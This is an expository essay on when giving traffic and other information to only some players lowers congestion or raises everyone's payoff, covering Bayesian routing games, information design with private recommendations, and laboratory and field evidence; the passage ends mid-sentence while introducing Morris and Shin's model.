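Informing half the drivers gives the lowest average travel time. Compared with informing nobody, it is a Pareto improvement but not a strict one, because the uninformed drivers' travel time is still 1. Informing everyone gives the same average as informing nobody.

As more drivers learn the state, average travel time falls on bad days and rises on good days. If nobody is informed, half the traffic takes the risky road every day, and the average is 0.75 on good days and 1.25 on bad days. A planner could not get the good-day average below 0.75, so all the waste is on bad days. Informing half the drivers lowers the bad-day average by 0.1875 and raises the good-day average by 0.0625. Informing the other half lowers the bad-day average by only another 0.0625 and raises the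 good-day average by another 0.1875. All the traffic then takes the risky road on good days, and it is no quicker than the safe one.

All drivers can share the gain if a different half of them is told about road conditions each day, chosen without regard to those conditions. Every driver then averages 0.9375 and is better off than if nobody were informed. A planner could lower the average further by privately recommending a road to each driver.

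Keeping the other half uninformed is harder. When half the drivers know the state, one more driver would save 0.125 by learning it, and drivers continue to benefit from learning it until everyone knows. The gain therefore disappears if the information is free to all. If drivers must instead buy it at a price equivalent to a cost of 0.125, half of them subscribe. Everyone's total cost is then 1, including the fee, so the seller keeps the entire saving. This price also maximizes the seller's revenue, because revenue when a share f of drivers subscribes is f(1 − f)/4, which equals the total that drivers save on the road. A public agency could charge the same price and divide the revenue equally among all drivers, which would leave each with a cost of 0.9375.

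### A safe road that gets busy too

Now suppose the safe road's cost also equals the traffic on it. The risky road costs x on good days and 3x on bad days, and good and bad days are equally likely. If nobody is informed, drivers expect the risky road to cost 2x. A third of them use it, and everyone's expected cost is 2/3.

If a small share f of drivers is informed, they again take the risky road on good days and the safe road on bad days. Let u be the share of all drivers who are uninformed and take the risky road. For an uninformed driver, the average travel time is ½(u + f) + ½(3u) on the risky road and 1 − u − f/2 on the safe road. These are equal when u = (1 − f)/3, so the average travel time for uninformed drivers is 2/3 − f/6. Informed drivers have a travel time of (1 + 2f)/3 on good days and (2 + f)/3 on bad days, which averages (1 + f)/2.

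| Share informed | Informed pay | Uninformed pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| An eighth | 0.563 | 0.646 | 0.635 |
| A quarter | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| More than a quarter | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Informing any share of the drivers makes both groups better off than informing nobody. When nobody is informed, a third of the traffic takes the risky road. Informed drivers take it on half of all days, so the safe road has less traffic on average, which benefits the uninformed drivers.

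When a quarter of drivers are informed, informed and uninformed drivers have the same average cost. Half the traffic then takes the risky road on good days and a quarter takes it on bad days, and the two roads cost the same on each kind of day. Only a quarter of the traffic has to switch roads when conditions change, so if more drivers are informed, some of them take the same road whatever the conditions, and nobody's cost changes.

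Informing everyone does no harm here because drivers who switch to the risky road on a good day slow down traffic there but speed it up on the road they leave. When the safe road always takes 1 unit of time, leaving it helps nobody, so informed drivers overuse the risky road on good days. Equilibrium traffic minimises the quantity Φ. When each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, Φ is half the total travel time, so fully informed drivers spread out just as a planner would direct them. They still do if the same fixed time is added to both roads. If the added times differ, the traffic pattern that minimises Φ no longer minimises total travel time, and it may be better to inform only some drivers.

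### When does an informed driver have an advantage?

Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, found how large an informed group can become before its members stop having quicker journeys than other drivers. In their simplest case, two parallel roads take equally long when empty. Each extra unit of traffic adds s to the safe road's cost, and adds g to the risky road's cost on good days and b on bad days, where s is between g and b. If the informed know the state exactly and the others know nothing, the informed pay less only while their share is below

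s/(g + s) − s/(b + s).

The threshold is the traffic that fully informed drivers would put on the risky road on good days minus the traffic they would put on it on bad days. With the costs in the last example, it is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. It doesn't depend on how often bad days occur.

Their main theorem covers any road network and any number of information services, whose reports may be inaccurate or correlated. It compares two groups that use different services as drivers move from one group to the other and all other groups stay the same size. Each group has a threshold size, and its travel time is shorter than the other's if and only if it is below that threshold. Its advantage never grows as it gets larger. Below the threshold, all of its members change route in response to their service's reports. If both groups are above their thresholds, only some members of each respond, and the two groups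 have the same travel time. A group with no information never has a shorter travel time than any other group.

However, drivers with poor information can have shorter travel times than drivers with good information. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, ten units of traffic choose between two roads. If x is the traffic on a road, the first road's travel time is 15 + x normally and 15 + 3x after an incident, which happens on a fifth of days. The second's is always 20 + 2x. Each driver uses one of two services that report whether there has been an incident. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. Solving the equilibrium conditions shows that users of the better service have a shorter average travel time than the others if they make up under about 17% of drivers, the same between 17% and 96%, and a longer one above 96%, because the congestion they cause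 one another then outweighs the benefit of better information.

Two equally accurate services can also leave their users with different travel times. If both are right 75% of the time and always agree, it doesn't matter which one a driver uses. If their errors are independent, either service's users have an advantage when they make up less than about 12% of drivers, because few others are reacting to the same report.

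These thresholds compare the groups with each other, not with the case where nobody is informed. The difference matters when drivers can choose a service freely. Wu and colleagues proved that the shares then settle where Φ is lowest and no driver wants to switch. If the safe road's cost equals its own traffic, they can settle at any informed share of at least a quarter, and everyone keeps the full gain. If the safe road's cost is always 1, they settle only when everyone is informed, and nobody gains.

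### Drivers who misjudge one another

Liu, Amin and Schwartz (2016), in *Effects of Information Heterogeneity in Bayesian Congestion Games*, compared informed and uninformed drivers with the case where nobody is informed. In their model, the main road is faster when empty but prone to incidents, while the alternative is slower but not prone to them. Informed drivers use a service that reports the main road's condition correctly with a probability above one half and up to 1. They calculated the traffic for every accuracy in that range, and the costs for a service that is always right.

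In their numerical example, 5,000 vehicles an hour make the trip. With x thousand vehicles on it, the main road takes 19 + x minutes normally and 19 + 3x after an incident, and the alternative takes 21 + 2x. If incidents happen on a fifth of days, their formulas give these average journey times in minutes:

| Share informed | Informed | Uninformed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.94 | 23.94 |
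| 28% | 23.49 | 23.64 | 23.60 |
| 76% | 23.49 | 23.94 | 23.60 |
| 80% or more | 23.64 | 23.64 | 23.64 |

The average is lowest when between 28% and 76% of drivers are informed. As the share rises through that range, the uninformed gradually lose everything they had gained. Between 76% and 80%, the average rises, even though each uninformed driver would still gain by becoming informed. If incidents happen on 60% of days instead, the best share is 73%.

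Part of this pattern comes from assuming that uninformed drivers know how often informed drivers hear of an incident, but don't know that these reports are accurate. They therefore don't realise that informed drivers leave the main road just when it is slowest. This makes them overestimate how slow it is for them, and none of them use it once 76% of drivers are informed. If they understood how informed drivers behave, as they do in Wu and colleagues' model, the advantage of being informed would disappear once 32% of drivers were informed, rather than 80%.

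The case for limiting the information would also become much weaker. As the model stands, informing everyone makes the average journey about three seconds longer than informing 28%. With correct beliefs, the best share would be about 29%, and informing everyone would add less than a fifth of a second. In both cases, informing everyone saves about 18 seconds compared with informing nobody, so in this example providing the information matters far more than limiting who gets it.

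Liu and colleagues point out that their results resemble those of simulations by Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan in 1991. In those simulations too, drivers did best on average when only some of them were informed, uninformed drivers gained from others' information, and informed drivers gained less as their number grew. This is a problem for navigation companies, because each new subscriber can make the service less useful to the others.

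### Roads that have bad days together

If rain slows both roads, instead of only one as in the examples so far, informing drivers can make every driver's journey longer on average. Suppose the short road takes kx² when it carries x drivers, and the long road takes 1 + ky² when it carries y. For both roads, k is 1 on dry days and 3 on wet days, and the two kinds of day are equally likely.

If nobody knows the weather, drivers plan for the average k of 2. Three quarters of them take the short road, and everyone's travel time is 1.125. If everybody knows the weather, they all take the short road on dry days, and their travel time is 1. On wet days two thirds take it, and everyone's travel time is 1.333. The average is then 1.167, so everyone is worse off than when nobody knows the weather.

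The forecast does its harm on dry days. A planner would put two thirds of the traffic on the short road on a dry day and five ninths on a wet one. Without a forecast, three quarters of drivers take the short road every day, which is too many in either case. The forecast brings wet-day traffic closer to the planner's choice, but on dry days it leads all drivers to take the short road.

Informing only some of the drivers can still lower the average travel time. If a share f of drivers is informed, and f is at most a third, the travel time is 0.5 + 0.375(1 + f)² for informed drivers and 1.125 + 0.375f² for uninformed drivers.

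| Share informed | Informed pay | Uninformed pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| One in nine | 0.963 | 1.130 | 1.111 |
| 30% | 1.134 | 1.159 | 1.151 |
| A third or more | 1.167 | 1.167 | 1.167 |

The average is lowest when one driver in nine is informed, but the uninformed are then worse off than if nobody were informed. Once more than about 29% are informed, the informed are worse off too. All the drivers could gain if they took turns being the informed ninth, since each would then average 1.111.

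The result also depends on the roads being in bad condition on the same days. If k is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability on each road, the cost is still 1.125 when no drivers are informed, but informing everyone lowers it to 1.120 because drivers can use the forecast to move from a wet road to a dry one.

Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, studied this kind of problem for two roads in general. They found that information is more likely to raise total costs when

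- one road takes much longer than the other when empty,
- costs rise more and more steeply with traffic,
- disruptions are of similar size on both roads, and
- conditions on the two roads are strongly and positively correlated.

The rain example meets all of these conditions. If the empty-road times did not differ, or if the travel times were kx and 1 + ky, the forecast would not change the average travel time.

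In a companion paper with the same main title, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) adapted the model to a finite number of players and tested its predictions in a laboratory. Participants chose between two roads that could become congested, with and without a report on conditions, and earned more when their travel costs were lower. The theory predicted that the reports would raise total costs when the capacities of the two roads rose and fell together, and lower total costs when the capacities varied independently. The results supported both predictions. Earnings were also lower among participants who changed roads more often.

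People may need time to adjust to new information. *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, another laboratory experiment, compared informing nobody, some users and all users. It was motivated by the historical data that people can now look up about traffic, restaurants and shops. Informing everyone was counterproductive at first, but people eventually changed their behaviour, and informing some or all of them then gave more efficient results than informing nobody. A new service could therefore look worse in a short trial than it would after people had adjusted to it.

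If conditions don't vary, experience can replace live information. In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) put 180 students in ten groups of 18 and had each group travel through the same network of eight overlapping routes 50 times. In five groups, each player committed to a complete route at the start. In the other five, players chose one road at a time and saw how many people had reached each junction. The predicted equilibrium was the same for both, and traffic in both quickly came close to it. Players without live information switched routes more often, but their switches cancelled out. Live traffic information therefore made little difference in this experiment, which had no accidents or bad weather for players to learn about.

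### Inaccurate reports

A less accurate report should usually go to fewer people. Suppose the safe road again always costs 1, and the informed receive a shared report that is right with probability a. As long as f is below 2a − 1, they all follow it, and the average cost is

1 − f(2a − 1 − f)/4.

The best share to inform is therefore (2a − 1)/2. With a perfect report, this is half the drivers, and informing them saves 0.0625 compared with informing nobody. With a report that is right 80% of the time, the best share is 30%, and the saving is only 0.0225. If 60% or more of drivers hear the less accurate report, it saves nothing.

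When roads are bad on the same days, a less accurate forecast can do less harm than a perfect one. In the rain example, giving everyone a forecast that is right three days in four raises the cost from 1.125 to 1.133, while a perfect forecast raises it to 1.167.

Inaccurate information can also be worse than none, even when perfect information would help. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) showed this in *Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?*, where commuters choose both a departure time and one of two routes, and each route's capacity varies at random. Telling all of them the exact capacities lowers their expected costs, but less accurate information may not, because they may change their departure times in a way that makes congestion worse. For example, if a wrong forecast of clear roads persuades many people to leave at the same time, they all join the same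 queue.

As Liu and colleagues note, De Palma and colleagues focused on the cases where one commuter or every commuter is informed, so their result doesn't identify the best share in between. Han, Yu and colleagues (2019) later used a similar model in *The value of pre-trip information on departure time and route choice*. They found that full information is more likely to help when capacity sometimes drops severely, even if the information is not completely accurate. If an accident could close most of a road, it may be worth giving everyone a rough warning.

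### Evidence from real traffic

*Mitigating Traffic Congestion* estimates the effect of the American 511 systems, federally supported services that report traffic conditions, using data from 99 urban areas between 1994 and 2014. Its method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in congestion in areas that adopted a system with the change over the same period in areas that had not. Adoption was associated with a significant fall in congestion, saving over $4.7 billion, 175 million hours of travel time and about 53 million gallons of fuel a year across American cities.

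Comparing cities with and without a service measures its effect on the whole city, including drivers who never used it, if congestion would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. The comparison can't show how the gain was divided between users and others, or whether a service with more users would have saved more or less. A 511 system also reports conditions and leaves the choice of route to the driver, whereas a navigation app can send thousands of people the same way.

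Another problem is that an app company's records mostly cover its users. Even comparing users with non-users could give the wrong answer. In the example where the safe road gets busy, once a quarter of drivers are informed, users and non-users have equally long journeys. The app would appear useless, even though everyone's journey is shorter than if nobody were informed. In the rain example with 30% informed, journey times are 1.134 for users and 1.159 for non-users. The app would appear to help, even though both groups would be better off if nobody had it.

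A trial that gives the app to a few randomly chosen drivers measures only what one more driver gains at the present share of users. That is a good guide to whether that driver should install the app. To find out how many drivers should have it, researchers would need to compare similar cities with different shares of users, or days in one city when the share differs for reasons unrelated to traffic. They would also need to measure the journeys of drivers without the app.

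## How can one work out whether some disclosure would help everyone?

For small games, a computer can answer this question if we know the players' payoffs and what each player already knows. There are endless ways to inform people, but we only need to consider a planner who privately recommends an action to each player. A standard calculation then finds the recommendations that help everyone the most, among those the players would be willing to follow. The calculation doesn't establish whether real players would follow them.

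### A planner who can only recommend

*Information design* means choosing what each player learns, with the rules of the game fixed, to change the equilibrium. In Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019), the planner first commits to a rule for turning the state into a private recommendation to each player. Chance then determines the state, and the players receive any signals they would have had anyway. Finally, the players receive their recommendations and choose their actions.

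Let ψ(θ) be the probability of state θ, and let σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) be the probability that in this state the planner recommends aᵢ to player i and a₋ᵢ to the others. If the players have no information of their own, they will follow the rule as long as, for every player i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

Σ ψ(θ) · σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every state and everything the others might do. These are the obedience constraints for correlated equilibrium, except that payoffs now depend on the state, and a recommendation can reveal something about it. A rule that satisfies all of them is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*.

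Bergemann and Morris (2016) proved in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* that these rules produce exactly the outcomes players could reach in equilibrium with some additional information. Suppose the players receive signals of any kind and play an equilibrium. If each player instead hears only the action they would have taken after their signal, they know less than before, but that action was the best choice after every signal that could have led to it, so it is also the best choice on average across those signals. The recommendations therefore satisfy the obedience constraints. Conversely, any recommendations that satisfy the constraints are themselves signals, and following them is an equilibrium.

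An example adapted from the 2019 survey shows how the constraints work. Two firms each decide whether to invest, and conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. A firm that invests gains 0.55 in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. Each firm also gains 2 whenever the other invests. If neither firm knows the conditions, a firm would lose 0.225 on average by investing, so neither invests and each gets 0. If both know, they invest only in good conditions, and each gets 1.275 on average.

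Now suppose a planner recommends investing whenever conditions are good, and with probability p when they are bad. A firm that hears this recommendation will follow it if ½ · 0.55 − ½ · p ≥ 0, so p can be as high as 0.55. A firm that invests in bad conditions loses 1, but the other firm gains 2, so both firms' expected payoffs rise with p. At p = 0.55, each firm expects 1.55. Both firms therefore do better when the planner hides some of the bad news than when they know nothing or everything.

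Whether the firms should get the same message depends on how their choices interact. If each earns an extra 0.1 when both invest, the planner should give both the same recommendation. A firm that is sure of the bonus needs less persuading, so p can rise to 0.72. If investing together instead lowers each firm's payoff by 0.05, the planner should recommend investing to only one firm at a time in bad conditions. Each firm then invests in half of those cases, slightly more than the 48% possible with a shared message. Bergemann and Morris conclude more generally that shared messages suit players who want to act alike, and private messages suit those who want to act differently.

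### Players who already know something

The planner can do less if each firm has its own tip about the conditions that is right 80% of the time. Without recommendations, a firm invests when its tip is good, and its expected payoff is 1.12. The best rule gets each firm to invest 31% of the time when conditions are bad, compared with 55% when firms have no tip, and raises its expected payoff to 1.43. If the firms know the conditions exactly, each has an expected payoff of 1.275, and the planner can't raise it. A tip that is right only 60% of the time doesn't restrict the planner, because it is too weak to change what a firm would do on its own.

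The planner now has fewer options. It can add to what players know but can't make them forget a tip, so a firm must be willing to obey after each tip it might have received. A single constraint, which only had to hold on average across good and bad tips, becomes two that must both hold.

Bergemann and Morris found exactly when one information structure restricts a planner at least as much as another in every game. The condition is that the signals from the two structures can be linked so that any player who has seen their signal from the first would learn nothing more from their signal from the second, either about the state or about the other players' signals from the second. With one player, this is the same as Blackwell's ranking, so a signal that lets a lone decision-maker achieve more also leaves a planner with less influence over that person.

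These calculations assume that the planner's recommendations can depend on the firms' tips. If she has to ask for the tips, the rule must also give firms an incentive to report them truthfully, as in Dai and Merotto's games with a mediator.

### The linear programme

Each obedience constraint multiplies the unknown probabilities σ by fixed numbers and adds up the results. Expected payoffs have the same form. We can therefore find the best rule with a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. Let Uᵢ⁰ be player i's expected payoff in the present equilibrium, and Uᵢ(σ) the expected payoff if everyone follows rule σ. The programme is to choose σ and t so as to

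maximise t

subject to

- every obedience constraint,
- Uᵢ(σ) − Uᵢ⁰ ≥ t for every player i, and
- probabilities σ that are never negative and add up to 1 in each state.

If players already have signals, the recommendations may depend on those too, and each player needs a set of obedience constraints for each signal.

The value of t is never negative, because the planner can always disclose nothing. If t is positive, some disclosure has an equilibrium in which every player gains at least t. If t is zero, no disclosure can make every player strictly better off. A second programme, which maximises the sum of payoffs while letting nobody lose, then shows whether some players could gain without hurting the others. For the two firms, t is 1.55 if they start with no information, 0.31 if they have the 80% tips, and zero if they know the conditions. If the game has several equilibria before any disclosure,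 t also depends on which one is used to calculate the present payoffs.

If only some players can receive signals, the others must act the same way whatever the state and whatever the planner recommends. The problem is still linear if we fix the other players' strategy in advance. We only need to add constraints ensuring that this strategy is their best response to what the informed players do.

In the three-player coin game, for example, players 1 and 2 can receive signals but player 3 cannot, so we solve one programme for each of player 3's actions.

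- If player 3 picks A or C, players 1 and 2 can still only play D and L. The only solution is therefore the original equilibrium, with A, and t is 0.
- If player 3 picks B, the planner can recommend U and L with probability p, and D and R otherwise. Player 3 gets 2 from B, 3p from A and 3(1 − p) from C. Player 3 therefore stays with B if p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and t is 1.

So the coin didn't have to be fair. No solution could give a higher t, because player 1 never gets more than 2 in this game.

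The problem is harder when uninformed players might randomise and we also want to find the best probabilities for them. Their probabilities then multiply the planner's, so the constraints contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear. Trying every fixed combination of their actions is possible only in small games, since ten uninformed players with three actions each already have 59,049 combinations.

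Even when everyone can receive signals, the programme can become too large to solve. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million combinations of actions, and the programme needs a probability for each one in every state. If the players are interchangeable, the planner only has to decide how many should take each action, which leaves 21 possibilities. Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, studied congestion games in which each player uses a single resource, such as one of several parallel roads. They found efficient methods for a small, fixed number of resources, but showed that the problem is intractable when there are many. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (2020) shows that in road networks the problem is NP-hard if players are not interchangeable, which means no known method can solve every large case in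 a practical amount of time.

### Recommending a road

In the earlier example, the safe road always costs 1, and the risky road costs x on good days and x + 1 on bad days. Suppose a planner recommends the risky road to a share g of drivers on good days and a share b on bad days, choosing them at random each time. Compared with the safe road, the risky road saves a driver 1 − g on good days and costs an extra b on bad days.

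A driver who hears "take the risky road" doesn't know which kind of day it is, but is more likely to hear this on good days if g is larger than b. Weighting each kind of day by how often drivers hear the recommendation, they obey if

g(1 − g) ≥ b².

Drivers hear "take the safe road" with probability 1 − g on good days and 1 − b on bad days. They obey if what they would lose by switching on bad days is at least as much as what they would gain on good days:

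b(1 − b) ≥ (1 − g)².

The average cost is 1 − ½[g(1 − g) − b²]. Without constraints, the planner would set g to ½ and b to 0, for an average cost of 0.875. But the risky road would then cost 0.5 on good days and 1 on bad days. Drivers who were supposed to take the safe road could only gain by switching, so the second constraint is the one that binds.

To find the best rule, let h = 1 − g, the share of drivers on the safe road on good days. When the second constraint holds with equality, h² = b − b². The saving compared with informing nobody, ½(h − h² − b²), then simplifies to ½(h − b). Substituting h = √(b − b²) and setting the derivative to zero gives h = ½ − b. The two equations give b = (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146, and g = 1 − √2/4, or about 0.646. The average cost is (5 − √2)/4, or about 0.896.

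| Arrangement | On the risky road, good days | On the risky road, bad days | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Everybody informed | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Half informed | 75% | 25% | 0.9375 |
| Private recommendations | 64.6% | 14.6% | 0.896 |
| Planner controls traffic | 50% | 0% | 0.875 |

Private recommendations achieve 83% of the saving that a planner could get by controlling the traffic directly, while informing half the drivers achieves 50%. Because the planner chooses at random whom to send where, every driver has the same expected cost before hearing a recommendation. Drivers told to take the safe road then have a cost of 1, the same as if nobody were informed, and the others have an expected cost of about 0.74. So even after hearing the recommendation, no driver is worse off than without information.

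Sending some drivers to the risky road on bad days makes that road slower, which discourages others from ignoring advice to take the safe road. The planner can then keep more drivers off the risky road on good days, when too many would otherwise use it.

*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2025) solves a problem with the same mathematics, in which firms decide whether to enter a market without knowing their production costs. It shows that a planner can carry out such a rule by dividing people into equal groups and giving everyone in a group the same recommendation. For the two roads, five groups are nearly enough. If the planner sends three randomly chosen groups to the risky road on good days and one on bad days, the average cost is 0.9.

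The planner doesn't have to reach every driver to help them all. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) models a central authority whose signals reach only some travellers, because others lack access or choose not to use them. In our example, suppose a fifth of drivers never receive recommendations. On good days, the planner sends half of the other drivers to the risky road, and on bad days she sends them all to the safe one. The uninformed fifth always take the risky road, at a cost of 0.6 on good days and 1.2 on bad days. They average 0.9, as do the informed drivers. Every driver is therefore strictly better off than when nobody is informed, and the uninformed gain as much as the rest, whereas they gained nothing when the planner told half the drivers the exact state.

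Das, Kamenica and Mirka show more generally in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2025, first published in 2017) that well-chosen information can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. In their model, the delay on the uncertain road doesn't depend on how many drivers use it, but the delay on the other road does. Suppose the first road has a delay of 0 when it is clear and 1 when there are roadworks, with equal probability, and the second has a delay of 0.25 + x, where x is the share of drivers using it. If nobody is informed, a quarter of drivers take the second road and everyone faces an average delay of 0.5. Public announcements can't improve on this average, however precise or vague they are, because drivers always move to the second road until it is no better than the first.

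Private recommendations can lower the average cost. If the first road is clear, the planner sends everyone along it. If it has roadworks, she sends 37.5% of drivers to the second road and the rest to the first. Drivers sent to the first road think it is probably clear and expect a cost of 0.385, compared with 0.394 if they switched, so they follow the recommendation. The average cost falls to 0.43, which is as low as the planner could get it by controlling the traffic herself.

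### A planner who cannot commit

The planner is tempted to break all these rules. On a bad day in the first road example, she would prefer to send no drivers to the risky road, rather than 14.6% of them. But if drivers expected that, b would be 0, and they would obey only if g were 1. Everyone would then take the risky road on good days, and the average cost would return to 1.

*Sending Information to Interactive Receivers Playing a Generalized Prisoners' Dilemma* (Eliaz and Serrano, 2010) studies a planner who knows the state and wants to maximise the sum of two players' payoffs. She privately gives each player a list of possible states. She cannot commit in advance to what she will disclose, and she cannot lie, so each list must include the true state. In the paper's example, each player chooses low, middle or high effort and receives the following payoff.

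| | Other player: low | Other player: middle | Other player: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Middle effort | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| High effort | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Two players each choose one of three actions. The effort each action involves depends on which of three equally likely states they are in, so they may not know how much effort they are choosing. Low effort is always best for the individual, but both players do better if both choose high effort.

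| State | Low effort | Middle effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
| 2 | a₂ | a₃ | a₁ |
| 3 | a₃ | a₁ | a₂ |

If both players know the state, both choose low effort and get 0. If neither knows it, they can both choose the same action every time. Depending on the state, that action is low, middle or high effort equally often, so each player expects (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.33. They can't deliberately shirk because they don't know which action is low effort.

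The planner can raise the players' total expected payoff from 2.67 to 3 by telling player 1 whether the state is 3 and telling player 2 nothing. Player 2 then always chooses a₂, and player 1 chooses a₃ in state 3 and a₁ otherwise. (The paper lists a₂ as player 1's choice in states 1 and 2, but its total matches only a₁.) Player 1's expected payoff is 2 and player 2's is 1.

Informing only one player leaves the other a third of a point worse off than informing nobody, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. But if a public coin toss decided which player to inform, each would expect 1.5 points before the toss, which is more than either would get if nobody were informed.

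Eliaz and Serrano proved that in a broad class of such games, the planner can't reveal any part of what she knows while treating the players alike, even though the game is symmetric. They consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If she always prefers more effort from either player, she can't reveal anything, whether or not she treats them alike. Giving the players different information can work when she likes high effort from both best and otherwise prefers their efforts to be as far apart as possible.

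The linear programme shows how much more she could achieve if she could commit. In the example, the best rule recommends high effort to both players a third of the time. Otherwise, it recommends high effort to one of them, chosen at random, and low effort to the other. Each player is told only an action, such as a₁, and can't tell whether it means high or low effort. Each expects (3 + 5 − 1)/3, or 2.33, which is 1 more than when neither is informed. Both players follow their recommendations because neither would expect more from another action.

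This rule would fail if the planner could not commit to it. Once she knew the state, she would always recommend high effort to both players, because that gives a total of 6 instead of 4. The players would realise this, work out the state from the recommended action, and choose low effort.

### Which equilibrium will the players choose?

A positive answer from the linear programme guarantees that a better equilibrium exists, but the players may settle on a different one. Koessler and colleagues give an example in which people can join a platform or stay out. Staying out gives a payoff of 1. If a share y of people join, each of them gets 4y or 4 − 4y, whichever is smaller, so the payoff from joining is 0 when nobody joins and when everybody does. Without recommendations, everyone gets an average payoff of 1 in every equilibrium.

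Now suppose the planner divides people into two halves. With equal probability, she invites the first half, the second half or nobody. If they follow her advice, those who join get 2, and everyone's expected payoff rises to 1.33. But if each person expects the others to ignore their invitations, joining would mean using an empty platform, so everyone stays out and gets 1, as they could have without the planner.

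Drivers on the two roads don't have this problem. Traffic settles where the average of Φ is lowest, and only one traffic pattern achieves this because the risky road slows down as it fills. Koessler and colleagues proved that in games like this, every equilibrium produces the outcome the planner intended. On any network where roads never get faster as traffic increases, all equilibria under the same information at least have the same expected total travel time. Information design is therefore easier for congestion than for platforms, bank runs and other situations in which people want to do what others do.

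Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, in *On Information Design in Games*, consider a planner who expects the players to choose the worst equilibrium for her. She can no longer rely on simple recommendations and must choose signals that leave the players with no bad equilibrium.

Bergemann and Morris give an example in which two players decide whether to invest. Player 1 knows whether conditions are good, which happens 10% of the time, and player 2 doesn't. When conditions are good, player 1 gets 0.5 by investing, whatever player 2 does. In all other cases, an investor gets 0.5 if the other player also invests and loses 1 otherwise. Without further signals, both players always invest in one equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium, only player 1 invests, and only when conditions are good.

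To rule this out, the planner creates a chain of signals. When player 2 receives their first signal, the probability is just over 2/3 that player 1 knows conditions are good and is therefore certain to invest, which makes investing worthwhile for player 2. In the remaining cases, conditions are bad, and player 1 receives a signal that player 2 has probably received that first signal, so player 1 invests too. Player 2's next signal means that player 1 has probably received player 1's signal, and so on. The planner can thus make both players invest nearly 20% of the time in every equilibrium. Compared with the worst equilibrium without these signals, player 1's expected payoff rises from 0.05 to almost 0.10, and player 2's from 0 to almost 0.10.

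The chain protects the planner from pessimistic players, but only if each player reasons many steps deep about what the other thinks.

### Do people follow recommendations?

In simple games, most people follow a mediator's recommendations when it is in their interest, but often not reliably enough to produce the predicted outcome. Forges and Ray review experiments on this. In a study by Duffy and Feltovich, participants followed about 75% of recommendations that satisfied the obedience constraints, meaning that each player does best by following them if the others do. They followed only 53% of those that did not, so they evidently distinguished good advice from bad.

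Whether people follow a recommendation seems to depend partly on what it tells them to do. Bone and colleagues used a game in which each player can be aggressive or cautious, and the worst outcome occurs when both are aggressive. Following either recommendation gained a player 3 points on average if the other player obeyed too. Yet participants followed 75% of recommendations to be cautious and 65% of those to be aggressive. Anbarci and colleagues found that people were less likely to follow recommendations when the resulting payoffs were more unequal. This could be a problem for rules that help everyone on average by favouring different people on different days.

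People are even less willing to give up their choice in advance, as players had to in Moulin and Vial's example. When Georgalos and colleagues offered a similar arrangement, fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it. About 70% of participants accepted a lottery with the same payoffs when it didn't involve another player, so risk alone can't explain why pairs refused the arrangement.

*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) tested recommendations in a game based on the model by Das and colleagues. Groups of five chose between box A, which was equally likely to be worth 30 or 10 points, and box B, which paid 30 − 5X points to each of the X people who chose it. When A was worth 30, the computer recommended it to everyone. When A was worth 10, it recommended B to two people and A to the other three. If everyone followed the recommendations, each person would average 22 points, compared with 20 in the equilibrium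 where nobody knows A's value and two people choose B.

Each of the 85 participants played ten rounds without recommendations and ten with them. They followed 75% of the recommendations. When A was worth 30, the average number of people choosing B fell from 1.90 to 1.28, still above the ideal of 0. When A was worth 10, the number rose from 1.73 to 2.49, past the ideal of 2.

Given the game's payoffs, the choices that Lu reports imply that the average group total rose from about 95 to about 101 points, out of a possible 110, with the recommendations. Lu instead reports a fall from 92.8 to 87.3 points, which doesn't fit those choices, and concludes that the recommendations backfired. The group total rose by about 10 points when A was worth 30 and barely changed when A was worth 10. By the same calculation, charging 5 points for choosing B, which Lu tested on another 85 people, did about equally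 well if the revenue counts toward the total. So the recommendations seem to have achieved some of the possible gain, but well under half of it.

Lu suggests that people who chose B against advice were gambling that others would obey and leave it uncrowded. If so, the gamble lowered their expected score. A person advised to choose A could expect 22.5 points by obeying. Switching to B would have earned 21.25 on average if everyone else had obeyed, and only about 17.7 given what the others actually did. Participants knew that a recommendation to choose A meant A was more likely to be worth 30, but Lu didn't tell them the exact probabilities, so some may not have realised how good the advice was. They also didn't learn to trust it over the ten rounds. When A was worth 10, the number of people choosing B drifted further above the ideal as the session went on.

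## Why can informing part of a large group beat informing all of it?

People who receive the same signal often overreact to it, and telling fewer of them limits the reaction. When everyone hears an announcement, each person follows it partly because the others will, so any error in it shifts everyone's actions. In other games, the recipients compete until most of the gain from the information disappears.

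### An announcement that everyone follows too closely

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied a large group of players who each want to be close to the state, θ, and close to one another. Traders in a financial market are in this position, because they care about what an asset is worth and about what others will pay for it. Let aᵢ be player i's action, Lᵢ the average squared distance between aᵢ and the others' actions, and L̄ the average of Lᵢ over the whole group. Player i's payoff is

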